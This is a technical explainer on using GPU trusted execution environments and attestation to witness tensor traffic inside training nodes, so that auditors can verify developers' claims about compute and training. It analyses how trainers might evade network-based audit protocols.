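# GPU trusted execution as a witness to AI training inside a node

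## Why would an auditor need to observe computation inside a training node?

Training a large language model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical weights on thousands of processors that the developer owns or rents. Outsiders often want to know what data the developer used, what procedure it followed, and how much computation the run took. Here, the trainer is the organisation that runs the training and controls the machines, and the auditor is the outside party that wants to check the trainer's claims.

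At present an auditor has little with which to check a trainer's reports. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act, about 10^25 floating-point operations, relies on self-reporting, as did the similar threshold in a 2023 United States executive order until its revocation in 2025. The paper proposes a protocol that would replace self-reporting with cryptographic proof, backed by a record of the traffic on the cables between servers. The protocol can miss activity inside the servers, and explaining why requires some background on how training is spread over many processors.

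### Which traffic leaves a node

A model consists of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. In one training step, the machines run a batch of text forward through the layers, which produces intermediate values called activations. They then work backwards from the error to compute gradients, which indicate how the weights should change, and use them to update the weights. Weights, activations and gradients are all arrays of numbers, or tensors.

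Large models do not fit on one GPU, so the trainer divides the work among several. A node is one server, typically with eight GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection, links the GPUs in a node through switch chips called NVSwitch. Traffic between nodes runs over a slower network. The GPUs exchange tensors mostly through collectives, which are operations that several GPUs take part in together. In an allreduce, each GPU contributes a tensor and receives the sum. In an allgather, each GPU contributes a piece of a tensor and receives the whole tensor. In a reduce-scatter, each GPU contributes a tensor and receives one piece of the sum.

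What travels, and how far, depends on how the trainer divides the work. There are four common ways, and large runs combine them.

| Division of work | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | Usual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All the weights, and its own share of the text | Gradients, once per update | Between nodes as well as inside |
| Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) | A slice of the weights, and its own share of the text | Weights just before use, gradients afterwards | Between nodes when the slices span nodes |
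| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | Activations forward and gradients back, at block boundaries | Between nodes |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, in every layer | Inside the node, over NVLink |

Tensor parallelism matters most here. Take a block that computes Y = f(XA)B, where X holds the activations, A and B are weight matrices, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. Cut A into two sets of columns, A₁ and A₂, and B into the matching sets of rows, B₁ and B₂. Then

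Y = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂.

One GPU computes the first term, another computes the second, and an allreduce adds them. The next layer needs that sum, so the GPUs can do little while they wait for it. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this communication happens in every layer, is hard to overlap with other work, and runs fast only over NVLink.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the delay from running tensor parallelism across nodes. A model with 80 layers needs two allreduces per layer, or 160 in each forward pass. Each takes under half a millisecond over NVLink at 600 gigabytes per second, but about 4 milliseconds over a network link at 50 gigabytes per second. The network total of 640 milliseconds is longer than the computation itself takes, so trainers keep each tensor-parallel group inside one node. As a result, the only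 traffic between nodes is data-parallel and pipeline-parallel, according to *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), which deals with runs on more than 9,600 GPUs.

The region an auditor cannot see is also growing. According to Fan and colleagues, NVLink now joins 72 GPUs in a single domain, compared with eight in a typical server. They arrange sharded training so that the frequent gathering of weights stays on NVLink and only the once-per-update synchronisation between copies crosses the slower network. When a trainer does this, the boundary that matters to an auditor is the edge of the NVLink domain, and even some of the sharded traffic never crosses it. Outsiders can seldom tell from published accounts where that boundary falls in a given run. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Life of a Token* that technical reports on leading models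 often omit the parallelisation strategy, the placement of the accelerators and the network topology.

### Commitments and Merkle roots

Under the protocol, the trainer must commit to specific data without revealing it. It does this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the data, called a commitment. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, or digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The trainer therefore cannot produce a different file later and claim it was the one it committed to.

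Checking any part of a file against a plain hash means hashing the whole file again. A Merkle tree avoids this. The trainer cuts a tensor into pieces X₀, X₁, and so on, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until only one hash, the Merkle root, is left. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, hashes each piece together with its position, so the root fixes the order of the pieces as well as their content.

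To open one piece out of eight, the trainer gives the auditor the piece and three neighbouring hashes, and the auditor recomputes the path up to the root. For a tensor of about a billion entries, the path has about 30 hashes. The auditor can therefore demand any entry and know that the trainer chose it before the demand came. However, a commitment doesn't show where the data came from, because a root over invented numbers looks the same as a root over real ones.

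The trainer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor that committed values satisfy a stated computation without revealing the values. Existing systems are still far from handling frontier training. VeriLoRA, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists as representative of the state of the art, proves single steps of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself.

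### The protocol of June 2026

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make proof less burdensome by checking a random sample of the work. Their protocol has five main steps and covers dense pre-training, the main training phase of models that use all their weights for every token.

1. Before training, the trainer writes a machine-readable specification of one training step: the layers, the number formats, the communication pattern, the rule for ordering the data. It then publishes H(H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(W₀)), where H is a hash, R a Merkle root, W₀ the initial weights, and ‖ joins strings together. The specification itself stays private. The auditor next picks random items from the committed dataset, and the trainer proves that it has run one full step on them. This is the "genesis proof".
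2. During training, the trainer publishes Merkle roots of six tensors per layer at every step, and links them into a chain so that it cannot reorder or replace them later.
3. Meanwhile a device on the network hashes the traffic between nodes and produces Merkle roots of its own.
4. The auditor has committed to a secret random seed in advance. It signs the end of the chain, which freezes the record, and only then opens the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the trainer must account for. The trainer reloads its stored weights and runs the chosen steps again on its own GPUs to recover the values.
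5. The trainer feeds those values to a public checking program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves the program ran correctly. The program checks each value against its published root, checks the sampled arithmetic in the GPU's own floating-point format and, for tensors that crossed a cable, checks the value against the network record as well.

The protocol can also keep a running total of, for example, floating-point operations. Each step proof then confirms that the total stays under a limit the trainer declared at the start.

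If a fraction f of a tensor's entries is wrong and the auditor samples k entries, the chance of missing every wrong entry is (1 − f)^k. With f at 1% and k at 4,605, that chance is about 10⁻²⁰. Coverage across steps is much weaker. An auditor who samples 1,000 steps has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing a fraud that affects 1% of all steps, but a 99% chance of missing a single bad step in a run of 100,000.

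All this is a blueprint. The three researchers benchmarked some parts of it, such as bit-exact repeatability on eight GPUs, and estimated the rest. They put a deployable proof of concept about 36 months away and list thirteen open problems. One is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model, which they say nobody had yet demonstrated in native floating-point arithmetic.

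### Why the trainer's own commitments are not enough

If the auditor drops the third step and relies on the rest, every root in the record comes from the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the trainer could then make internally consistent commitments to "phantom computations".

Sampled proofs check that committed numbers are consistent with one another, but not which machine computed them. They would catch a record full of random numbers, which fails as soon as the checker recomputes a multiplication. But a trainer could declare a modest run, compute it on hardware the auditor does not know about, and stream the resulting roots on schedule while the audited cluster trains something much larger. Every sampled entry would pass because the arithmetic is right. This forgery takes about as much compute as the declared run, so it is worthwhile when the larger run is worth much more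 than the declared one, which is exactly the case a compute threshold is meant to catch.

The genesis proof does not fix this, since it covers only the first step. The auditor needs a witness, something outside the trainer's control that records what the machines did.

The protocol offers two such witnesses on the network. The stronger is a passive tap that the auditor owns and installs on the cables. It copies the traffic at full speed, strips out the fields that vary between transmissions, and hashes the contents. The auditor can trust the tap on physical grounds, having chosen and installed it and being able to inspect it for tampering. The weaker witness is a programmable network card in the trainer's own servers. It runs signed firmware and reports its hashes over a channel secured by a device key and a controlled boot process. The auditor must therefore rely on cryptography and trust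 whoever made the card and wrote its firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rate the card below the tap against an adversary who can corrupt firmware or the supply chain. They propose it for early adopters, since trainers could deploy it on existing clusters, but want taps everywhere in the long run.

Neither witness is ready. The thirteen open problems include building an open, formally verified tap that hashes at 400 gigabits per second or more, and finding a stable rule for matching the bytes on a cable to entries in a tensor. In the formal appendix, the tap computes its digests with a secret key. In the base model, both the trainer and the tap are trusted with that key, and the appendix leaves collusion between them unresolved.

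A working network witness would still add a lot. It would catch a mismatch between a committed tensor and the bytes that carried it. It would also give a crude check on the length of the run, because the auditor could detect extra rounds of communication just by comparing the number the cables carried with the number implied by the declared step count.

### Two layers, on two nodes or on one

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a network of two layers, one on each of two nodes. Small numbers make the mechanism plain.

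Suppose the input is (1, 2). Node 1 holds the first layer, which has two units. The first unit adds the inputs and gets 3, and the other unit subtracts the second input from the first and gets −1. A function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the activation is (3, 0). Node 1 publishes roots for the input, the raw result and the activation, and sends (3, 0) over the cable. Node 2 holds the second layer, with weights 2 and 5, and computes 2·3 + 5·0 = 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is 1, and node 2 sends the gradient (2, 5) back to node 1. The tap on the cable has now hashed two messages, one in each direction.

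Later the auditor challenges the first entry of the activation. The trainer opens the input and the first unit's weights against their roots, and the checker recomputes 1 + 2 = 3 and confirms that ReLU leaves 3 unchanged. The trainer must then open the forward message's record from the tap, which is the witness. That record must hold a 3 at the position the specification dictates for that entry. The trainer did not help make the record, so if node 1 had sent a different value, the record would not match the recomputed 3.

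If both layers are instead on two GPUs of the same node, the activation (3, 0) and the gradient (2, 5) travel over NVLink. The tap records nothing, because nothing crosses the cable. The trainer can still publish every root, and the checker can still confirm that 1 + 2 = 3. Only the last comparison is impossible, because there is no outside record to open. The GPUs may have computed these values, or they may have done other work while the trainer prepared its record on another machine.

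Tensor parallelism splits the work differently but gives the same result. The first GPU takes the first unit and its outgoing weight and computes 2·3 = 6, the second computes 5·0 = 0, and an allreduce over NVLink adds the two. In a real model, this happens in every layer of every step. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and one activation tensor for 2,048 tokens is about 67 megabytes. With two allreduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, the summed tensors total roughly 34 gigabytes for that small part of a batch. None of this data reaches a cable that the auditor could tap.

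### Open problem 8

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their network witnesses cannot observe NVLink traffic. Their open problem 8 is whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the GPU itself could fill this gap by continuously hashing the contents of the collectives inside a node, at the bandwidth training requires, and attesting the hashes to the auditor. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter, and it can sign statements about what it has loaded. The researchers say that NVIDIA's current version, Confidential Computing, offers neither the interface nor the throughput for this. They also leave open what minimal set of hardware features would be enough.

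Proposals for security hardware in AI chips predate the June 2026 protocol. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) surveyed ways for developers to make their claims checkable, and its eighth recommendation called on industry and academia to develop hardware security features for AI accelerators. TEEs were then available only on general-purpose hardware, and the report expected that adapting them to specialised AI chips would be costly and might need a different design altogether. It focused mainly on preventing the theft of models and data, for example by guaranteeing that a model would never leave a particular chip. Open problem 8 in the protocol adds a further requirement, a running record of what the chips exchange.

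Without a witness inside the node, an auditor loses only part of its evidence about a large run that combines sharded data parallelism across nodes with tensor parallelism within them. The sampled proofs still check committed values against one another, and the network witness still covers the weights and gradients that pass between nodes. Those gradients depend on the tensor-parallel work that produced them, so a trainer that tampered with the declared computation in a way that changed the outgoing gradients would fail the check when a sample fell on one of them. But for the committed activations and partial sums, the auditor has only the trainer's roots, with no independent record that ties these values to tensor-parallel work done in a particular node at a particular time.

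The gap is widest for work that leaves no trace in the outgoing traffic. Between two declared steps, a node could run part of an undeclared job in which its GPUs exchange data only with one another. Comparing step counts would not reveal this job, because that check works only for training that needs communication between nodes at every step. If a whole run fits inside one NVLink domain, which can now hold 72 GPUs, the network witness has no training traffic to record, and the auditor again has only the trainer's own record.

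## How does a GPU's trusted execution environment work, and what does its attestation prove?

NVIDIA built its GPU TEE to protect a customer from the operator of a rented machine. For example, a bank may want to run a model on a cloud provider's GPUs without letting the provider read its data or alter the results. An auditor of a training run instead needs evidence about what the customer did. Whether the TEE provides that evidence depends on what the chip measures and signs.

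NVIDIA introduced Confidential Computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. It extends a CPU trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, that protects a whole virtual machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical computer, can normally read everything inside them. The CPU TEE prevents this by controlling access to each confidential virtual machine and encrypting its memory with a temporary key. The GPU driver and the customer's programs run inside the confidential virtual machine and make up the guest. Everything outside it, including the hypervisor and the operator's administrators, is the host, which the design treats as hostile.

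NVIDIA has published only outlines of how the GPU's trusted execution environment works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest on an H100 server. They instrumented the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted what the closed parts sent and received, and checked their inferences against NVIDIA's patents. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents differ on which on-chip processor performs attestation, and the researchers could not determine from outside which is right. They consider this uncertainty harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

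### From the fused key to a running program

The chain of trust starts with a private key, unique to each GPU, which NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. In the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) states that the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. NVIDIA says that no software or firmware can read the private key.

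When the GPU powers on, several small processors on the chip start in sequence, and a process called secure boot checks each one's firmware before it runs. Code in read-only memory authenticates the firmware of a security processor, and on some boards an external security chip checks it too. The driver then supplies signed images for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The security processor verifies a small loader, and the loader verifies the main image. NVIDIA writes and signs all the firmware, so neither a trainer nor an auditor could add a hashing routine to it without NVIDIA's cooperation.

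Secure boot doesn't show which signed version is running, since an old release with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The GPU therefore also performs a measured boot, in which it hashes firmware and settings and keeps the hashes for its attestation report.

The host turns on confidential mode with a command over PCIe, the link between CPU and GPU, or through the server's management controller. The setting takes effect at the next reset. During that reset, the GPU locks its memory until the firmware has erased it, so nothing from an earlier job survives, and the firmware sets up a firewall against the host.

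The driver in the guest and the GPU now need shared keys, but the host can read everything on the link between them, so they use a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a, the GPU picks b and sends g^b, and both can compute g^(ab). An eavesdropper who sees only g^a and g^b cannot compute it in practice. From this shared secret, the two sides derive separate keys for separate purposes. Gu and colleagues list 44 on an H100, of which 32 protect the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of the GPU. A hostile host could answer the exchange in the GPU's place, so the driver also needs the GPU's certificates and report to verify that a genuine GPU is at the other end.

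The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so the guest encrypts data, such as a batch of training text, and places it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it, and decrypts it into protected GPU memory. Results return the same way. The cipher, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to detect any change. Both ends also count messages and feed the count into the encryption. If the host records a message and sends it again, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

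The protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware blocks that engine from all other memory, and any attempt to access memory outside the region causes a fault. Copy engines encrypt all data that leaves the region for unprotected memory.

Inside the region, however, code and data are in plaintext. The H100's memory chips (HBM) share a package with the processor, and the GPU doesn't encrypt the data it stores in them. Access control protects that data, as does the difficulty of probing a dense, multi-layer package without destroying it. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. According to the August 2025 release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses external memory chips, does encrypt memory traffic. The notes describe no such encryption for the B200,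 NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU of that generation. Plaintext memory is useful for a witness because a hashing unit on the chip could read tensors directly.

The remaining step is to block the host's usual ways of inspecting a GPU. Normally an administrator can read and write the chip's control registers through a 16-megabyte window on PCIe. Gu and colleagues read the entire window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still held a visible value. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do. Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters. NVIDIA says it disables the counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing, which is roughly the information an auditor would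 want.

Gu and colleagues found gaps in the protection of control messages. The contents of commands from the driver to the GPU System Processor are encrypted, but much of the surrounding bookkeeping is in plaintext that the host can change. By altering the pointers to the next message, a host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals that confirm GPU memory has been erased are also unprotected. They could not assess the path that carries training data and kernels (the programs a GPU runs) because NVIDIA's CUDA software for that path is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

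### The attestation report, field by field

Attestation lets someone outside the GPU check its identity and state. The checking program, called the verifier, can run in the guest or send the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.

Each request contains a nonce, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU includes in the data it signs. A report saved from an earlier request contains the wrong nonce and fails. NVIDIA's service also stores each nonce for 24 hours with a hash of the device's public key, and a server that has already processed the pair rejects it. The nonce proves that the GPU signed the report after the request, but not where the GPU is, so a trainer could relay the request to a different machine and return that machine's report.

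**The attestation key.** The GPU doesn't sign reports with its fused key directly. At each full reset it derives an attestation key from a secret in the fuses and the hashes of specific firmware:

attestation key = D(fused secret, firmware measurements),

where D is a fixed derivation function. The same chip with the same firmware always derives the same key. If any of that firmware changes, so does the key, and the new firmware cannot sign as the old. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties the report to one physical chip.

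**The certificate chain.** Five certificates connect the report to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Holds the public key that checks the report |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies the individual chip |
| Provisioner | The driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identities |
| Model | The driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
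| Root | The driver, then replaced by a local copy | Anchors the chain and signs itself |

The verifier replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy of NVIDIA's root, as the last row shows, because a dishonest driver could supply a full set of forged certificates, including a root that makes the others look valid. A valid chain shows that NVIDIA made the chip, provided that NVIDIA's signing keys are safe.

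A signature can be valid even if NVIDIA has since revoked a certificate in its chain, for example because a key leaked. The verifier therefore checks the status of those certificates with an NVIDIA service, and rejects the evidence if NVIDIA has revoked any. An offline verifier can use stored status data, but Nertney warns that it may be out of date.

The body of the attestation report has 64 measurement records. Each holds a measurement specification, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU).

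To check the hashes in the report, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions and fetches the matching reference values, which are lists of permitted hashes that NVIDIA signs through a separate certificate chain. A single mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail attestation. The comparison also detects some settings. For example, a GPU fails if it is in NVIDIA's developer mode, which keeps encryption on but reopens the performance counters. If everything matches, the auditor knows the firmware is a version NVIDIA approved. To learn what that firmware does, the auditor would have to trust NVIDIA's description or inspect the code, most of which is closed.

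The guest decides whether to act on the attestation result. In confidential mode the driver blocks work until someone sets a "ready" bit, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, the user can set it by hand without running the attestation software. A successful check also applies only to the moment it was run, and NVIDIA's blog post on performance, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up.

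### What the two reports leave out

The CPU has its own attestation report, which covers different things from the GPU's. Both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP hash the initial contents of the virtual machine and sign the hash with a key whose certificate chain leads back to the CPU maker. Programs loaded later appear in the evidence only if software that has already been measured hashes them before they start.

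| Question | GPU report | CPU report |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip from its maker? | Yes, for the GPU | Yes, for the CPU |
| Which firmware is it running? | GPU firmware | CPU security firmware |
| Is confidential mode on? | For the GPU | For the virtual machine |
| Which operating system did the guest start? | No | Yes, if the measurement covers it |
| Which training program did the guest load? | No | Only if the guest's measured software recorded it |
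| Which kernels ran, and in what order? | No | No |
| Which data, weights or gradients did they use? | No | No |

Suppose a trainer attests a node on Monday and trains a declared small model. On Tuesday it resets the same GPUs, attests them again, and trains an undeclared model on different data. The GPUs have the same identity keys, firmware and settings on both days, so their reports differ in their nonces and signatures but not in anything that describes the work. If the guest boots from the same image on both days and loads its training program from a disk afterwards, the measurements in the CPU's report also match.

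Attestation could cover more of the training run if the trainer put the training program into the guest's measured image, locked the image against changes, and published its hash. The CPU report would then identify the program that the guest started. But most training programs read settings and data from files, and changing one line of a settings file can alter the size of the model. The guest would have to hash those files too, and the auditor would have to study the program to be sure that it reads no other inputs.

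Even knowing the identity of the program and its inputs does not show what was executed, because a program can stop halfway or skip steps after an error. To record what happened, some measured component would have to log events as they occur and get the log signed. The driver in the guest could possibly log kernel launches and record that it requested an allreduce. But the tensors in a collective can pass from GPU to GPU over NVLink without entering the guest's memory, so the driver would not have access to the exchanged values, which a witness would need to hash for open problem 8.

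### How firmly the CPU and GPU evidence fit together

NVIDIA's attestation service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements against reference values, and a data owner can then release decryption keys to the virtual machine. This works well for the customer, who can enforce the result by withholding the keys until both checks pass.

Checking two reports together does not show that they come from one machine, though. Gu and colleagues describe a GPU report that covers hashes and version information, and nothing in their description identifies the CPU or the virtual machine. If an auditor sends one nonce to both chips and receives two valid reports, it learns that a genuine GPU and a genuine CPU each responded, but the chips could be in different buildings.

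The guest can supply the missing connection through the 64-byte field that TDX and SEV-SNP reports each have for data of the guest's choice. A binding could work as follows.

1. The auditor sends a nonce to the guest.
2. The guest passes the nonce to its GPU, receives the GPU's report, and checks the certificates and measurements.
3. It computes H(nonce ‖ GPU report) and puts the result in the 64-byte field.
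4. The CPU signs a report that contains both the measurement of the guest and this hash.
5. The auditor checks both reports, recomputes the hash, and compares the guest's measurement with the image it expected.

A match shows that a particular measured guest had this GPU report. Beyond that, the auditor relies on the guest's software. If that software accepts GPU reports only from the device it has exchanged keys with, the report describes the GPU that does the guest's work. Otherwise, the hash shows only that the guest received the report. The binding is only as strong as the CPU TEE and the code inside the guest, and the GPU's signature does not strengthen it.

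The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine more than the reverse. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it also undermines the GPU's protection. The attacker would not obtain the fused key, and the GPU would keep producing valid reports about its firmware even while the attacker controlled its driver.

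A newer arrangement, called Trusted I/O, would move part of the binding out of the guest's software. Trusted components on the CPU's side authenticate the GPU, check its measurements, and control its access to the virtual machine's private memory. The hardware at each end encrypts the PCIe link, so no bounce buffer is needed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents this as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, however, the notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver still listed only the bounce-buffer method for Hopper and Blackwell, and the first pieces of Trusted I/O support reached the Linux kernel in February 2026. The guest makes the final decision on whether to accept the device, so the auditor would still need to know what the guest does with the evidence.

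### Several GPUs in one trusted environment

A witness for traffic inside a node needs a TEE that includes all the node's GPUs. According to NVIDIA's documents, its Confidential Computing now supports multi-GPU workloads. It once didn't support them on either Hopper or Blackwell, and a published taxonomy still described them as unsupported as late as April 2026.

| System | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | NVLink traffic |
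|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Not used |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8, with 4 NVSwitches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | One trusted environment for a rack of 72, as NVIDIA describes it | Encrypted |

The first software for Hopper allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches of an H100 or H200 server to a single virtual machine. NVIDIA announced that it was generally available with driver version 570 and later. In this mode, attestation covers the GPUs and the configuration of the switches, which the collectives pass through.

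As the name suggests, traffic over PCIe stays encrypted, but traffic over NVLink does not. Nertney's 2023 white paper suggested otherwise, since it listed NVLink among the links an attacker might tap and stated that anything entering or leaving the GPU had to be encrypted. The 2025 edition no longer mentions NVLink in that passage and states that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute the choice to performance. They explain that encrypting NVLink traffic without special hardware would require separate keys for each pair of GPUs, and an eight-GPU node has 28 pairs. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into an unprotected buffer, and the receiving GPU would copy it out and decrypt it.

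If NVLink traffic is unencrypted, an attacker with physical access to the links can read tensors or change them in transit. If a tensor changed between two GPUs, witnesses at the sending and receiving ends would hash different values. An auditor could detect the change by comparing the two records, but not from one record alone.

As of August 2025, NVIDIA supported Protected PCIe only on air-cooled eight-GPU systems and only with its own communication library, NCCL. Developer tools did not work in this mode. In both the single-GPU and eight-GPU modes, NVIDIA also ruled out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU. In a training run that spans many servers, traffic between nodes therefore has to pass through the guest.

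Blackwell added encryption hardware to NVLink. In an August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that assigns up to eight GPUs to one virtual machine and encrypts the links between them. But NVIDIA's software still had a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine, according to that month's release notes. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports that NVLink does not appear in an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine. Someone replies that a coming release will support it, and the user later confirms that eight-GPU B200 systems work with the 590 driver.

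NVIDIA has since made this part of a standard configuration. The *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers Reference Architecture, a tested combination of hardware and software for confidential workloads, list multi-GPU support for the H100 and H200 in Protected PCIe mode and for the B200. Version 1.1.0 adds the B300. According to the notes, every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode and, for multi-GPU use, must belong to the same virtual machine. Each GPU has its own identity key, so a node with eight GPUs should produce eight reports from eight different chips, and an auditor could treat a missing report as a sign that a GPU is outside the trusted environment.

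An eight-GPU limit still excludes the largest NVLink domains. Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's technical description of the newer Rubin platform lists confidential computing as not available on Grace. The GPU TEE needs a CPU TEE, so the scheme does not cover these racks, where a network witness may have nothing to record.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is meant to remove this limit. It combines 72 Rubin GPUs with a new CPU, Vera, that supports confidential computing, and NVIDIA describes the result as one trusted environment across the rack. Encryption covers the links between GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices. NVIDIA also promises attestation that checks the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values, which would identify more of the system than a Hopper GPU report does. Comparing a workload with a reference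 value still identifies only what someone loaded, not the tensors that the GPUs later exchanged.

NVIDIA makes these claims about its own product, including the claim that security barely reduces speed. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists Rubin among the platforms that support Confidential Computing, but the Confidential Containers notes, up to version 1.1.0, do not cover any Rubin system.

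### An accelerator TEE without a CPU TEE

NVIDIA chose to rely on a confidential virtual machine. The British chipmaker Graphcore took another approach with IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a set of additions to its AI accelerators, which it calls intelligence processing units (IPUs). *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX.

ITX treats the host as untrusted, including its CPU. The accelerator has its own root of trust, which attests the device and controls the start of a protected job. Encryption engines on the chip check and decrypt code and data as they arrive, at the full speed of the PCIe link. Code and data are in plaintext only on the accelerator chip, whereas on an H100 system they are also in plaintext inside the guest, where the driver prepares them for the GPU.

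The design supports training by several parties who do not trust one another, where one might supply the model and others the data. Each party encrypts its contribution, and extensions to Graphcore's compiler and runtime software let the accelerator combine the contributions without a CPU TEE. An IPU's compiler also plans the computation and data movement before the program starts, which makes the plan easier to measure as a whole than the stream of kernel launches a GPU receives from its driver while the job runs.

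Graphcore included experimental support for ITX in a production chip, the GC200, and the researchers tested it on a development board with standard training workloads. They reported a performance overhead of less than 5%, and up to 17 times the performance of a CPU-based system protected by AMD SEV-SNP. Much of the gap between the two systems probably exists because an AI accelerator is faster than a CPU at this kind of work, with or without security features. The overhead figure is a better measure of how much the protection slows training, though it comes from a prototype and the designers' own tests.

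ITX appeals to an auditor because it removes the need to trust a CPU maker and the guest's software, and the need to bind two reports together. Its encryption engines are designed to keep data secret and intact as it enters and leaves the chip. To serve as a witness, the chip would also have to hash the tensors it exchanges and sign the hashes during the run.

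## What changes when the trainer runs the witness?

In ordinary confidential computing, one party owns the workload and another runs the machine. In an audit of a training run, the trainer usually does both, and the auditor is outside the machine.

| | Ordinary confidential computing | Witness run by the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the host, power and building | Cloud provider | Trainer |
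| Who chooses the guest software and driver | Tenant | Trainer |
| Who checks the attestation report | Tenant | Auditor |
| Whom the checker suspects | Cloud provider | Trainer |
| What the checker needs | Secrecy for its data, and correct results | A true and complete record |
| Who else needs secrecy | Nobody | Trainer, for its weights and data |
| Physical attacks | Chipmakers largely exclude them | The trainer has access and time |
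| If the TEE is off | The tenant withholds its data | The trainer can work unrecorded |

On a rented machine, the tenant controls the guest, which stops if the host tampers with its messages. When the trainer controls both guest and host, the encrypted bounce buffer and the session keys only protect one part of the trainer's system from another. The trainer can configure the guest to share its keys with the host or misreport what it ran. Even with control of both, the trainer cannot, for example, read the GPU's fused key or sign its own firmware. A witness would therefore have to run in a part of the GPU that the guest cannot alter, or in guest software that the auditor has reviewed and can identify by its measurement.

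The chipmakers' promises also don't cover everything an auditor needs. After a recent attack that used a cheap circuit board placed between processor and memory, Intel and AMD said that physical access is outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. A trainer has physical access every day. The promises also sometimes fail within their stated limits. AMD treats motherboard firmware as untrusted because the operator controls it, yet a malicious host could use that firmware to forge attestation reports, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

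Many attacks on TEEs leak the workload's data. These matter less to the auditor when the trainer runs the witness, because the trainer already has that data. The auditor has to worry about a leak only if it exposes a key that signs the record. The trainer will accept a witness only if it keeps the trainer's weights and data secret from the auditor, so the witness can publish digests but not tensors.

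### What the trainer might try

An ideal GPU witness would hash every tensor that the GPUs in a node exchange over NVLink, number the entries, and sign them with a key that nobody can extract. No such device exists, and even this one would leave gaps.

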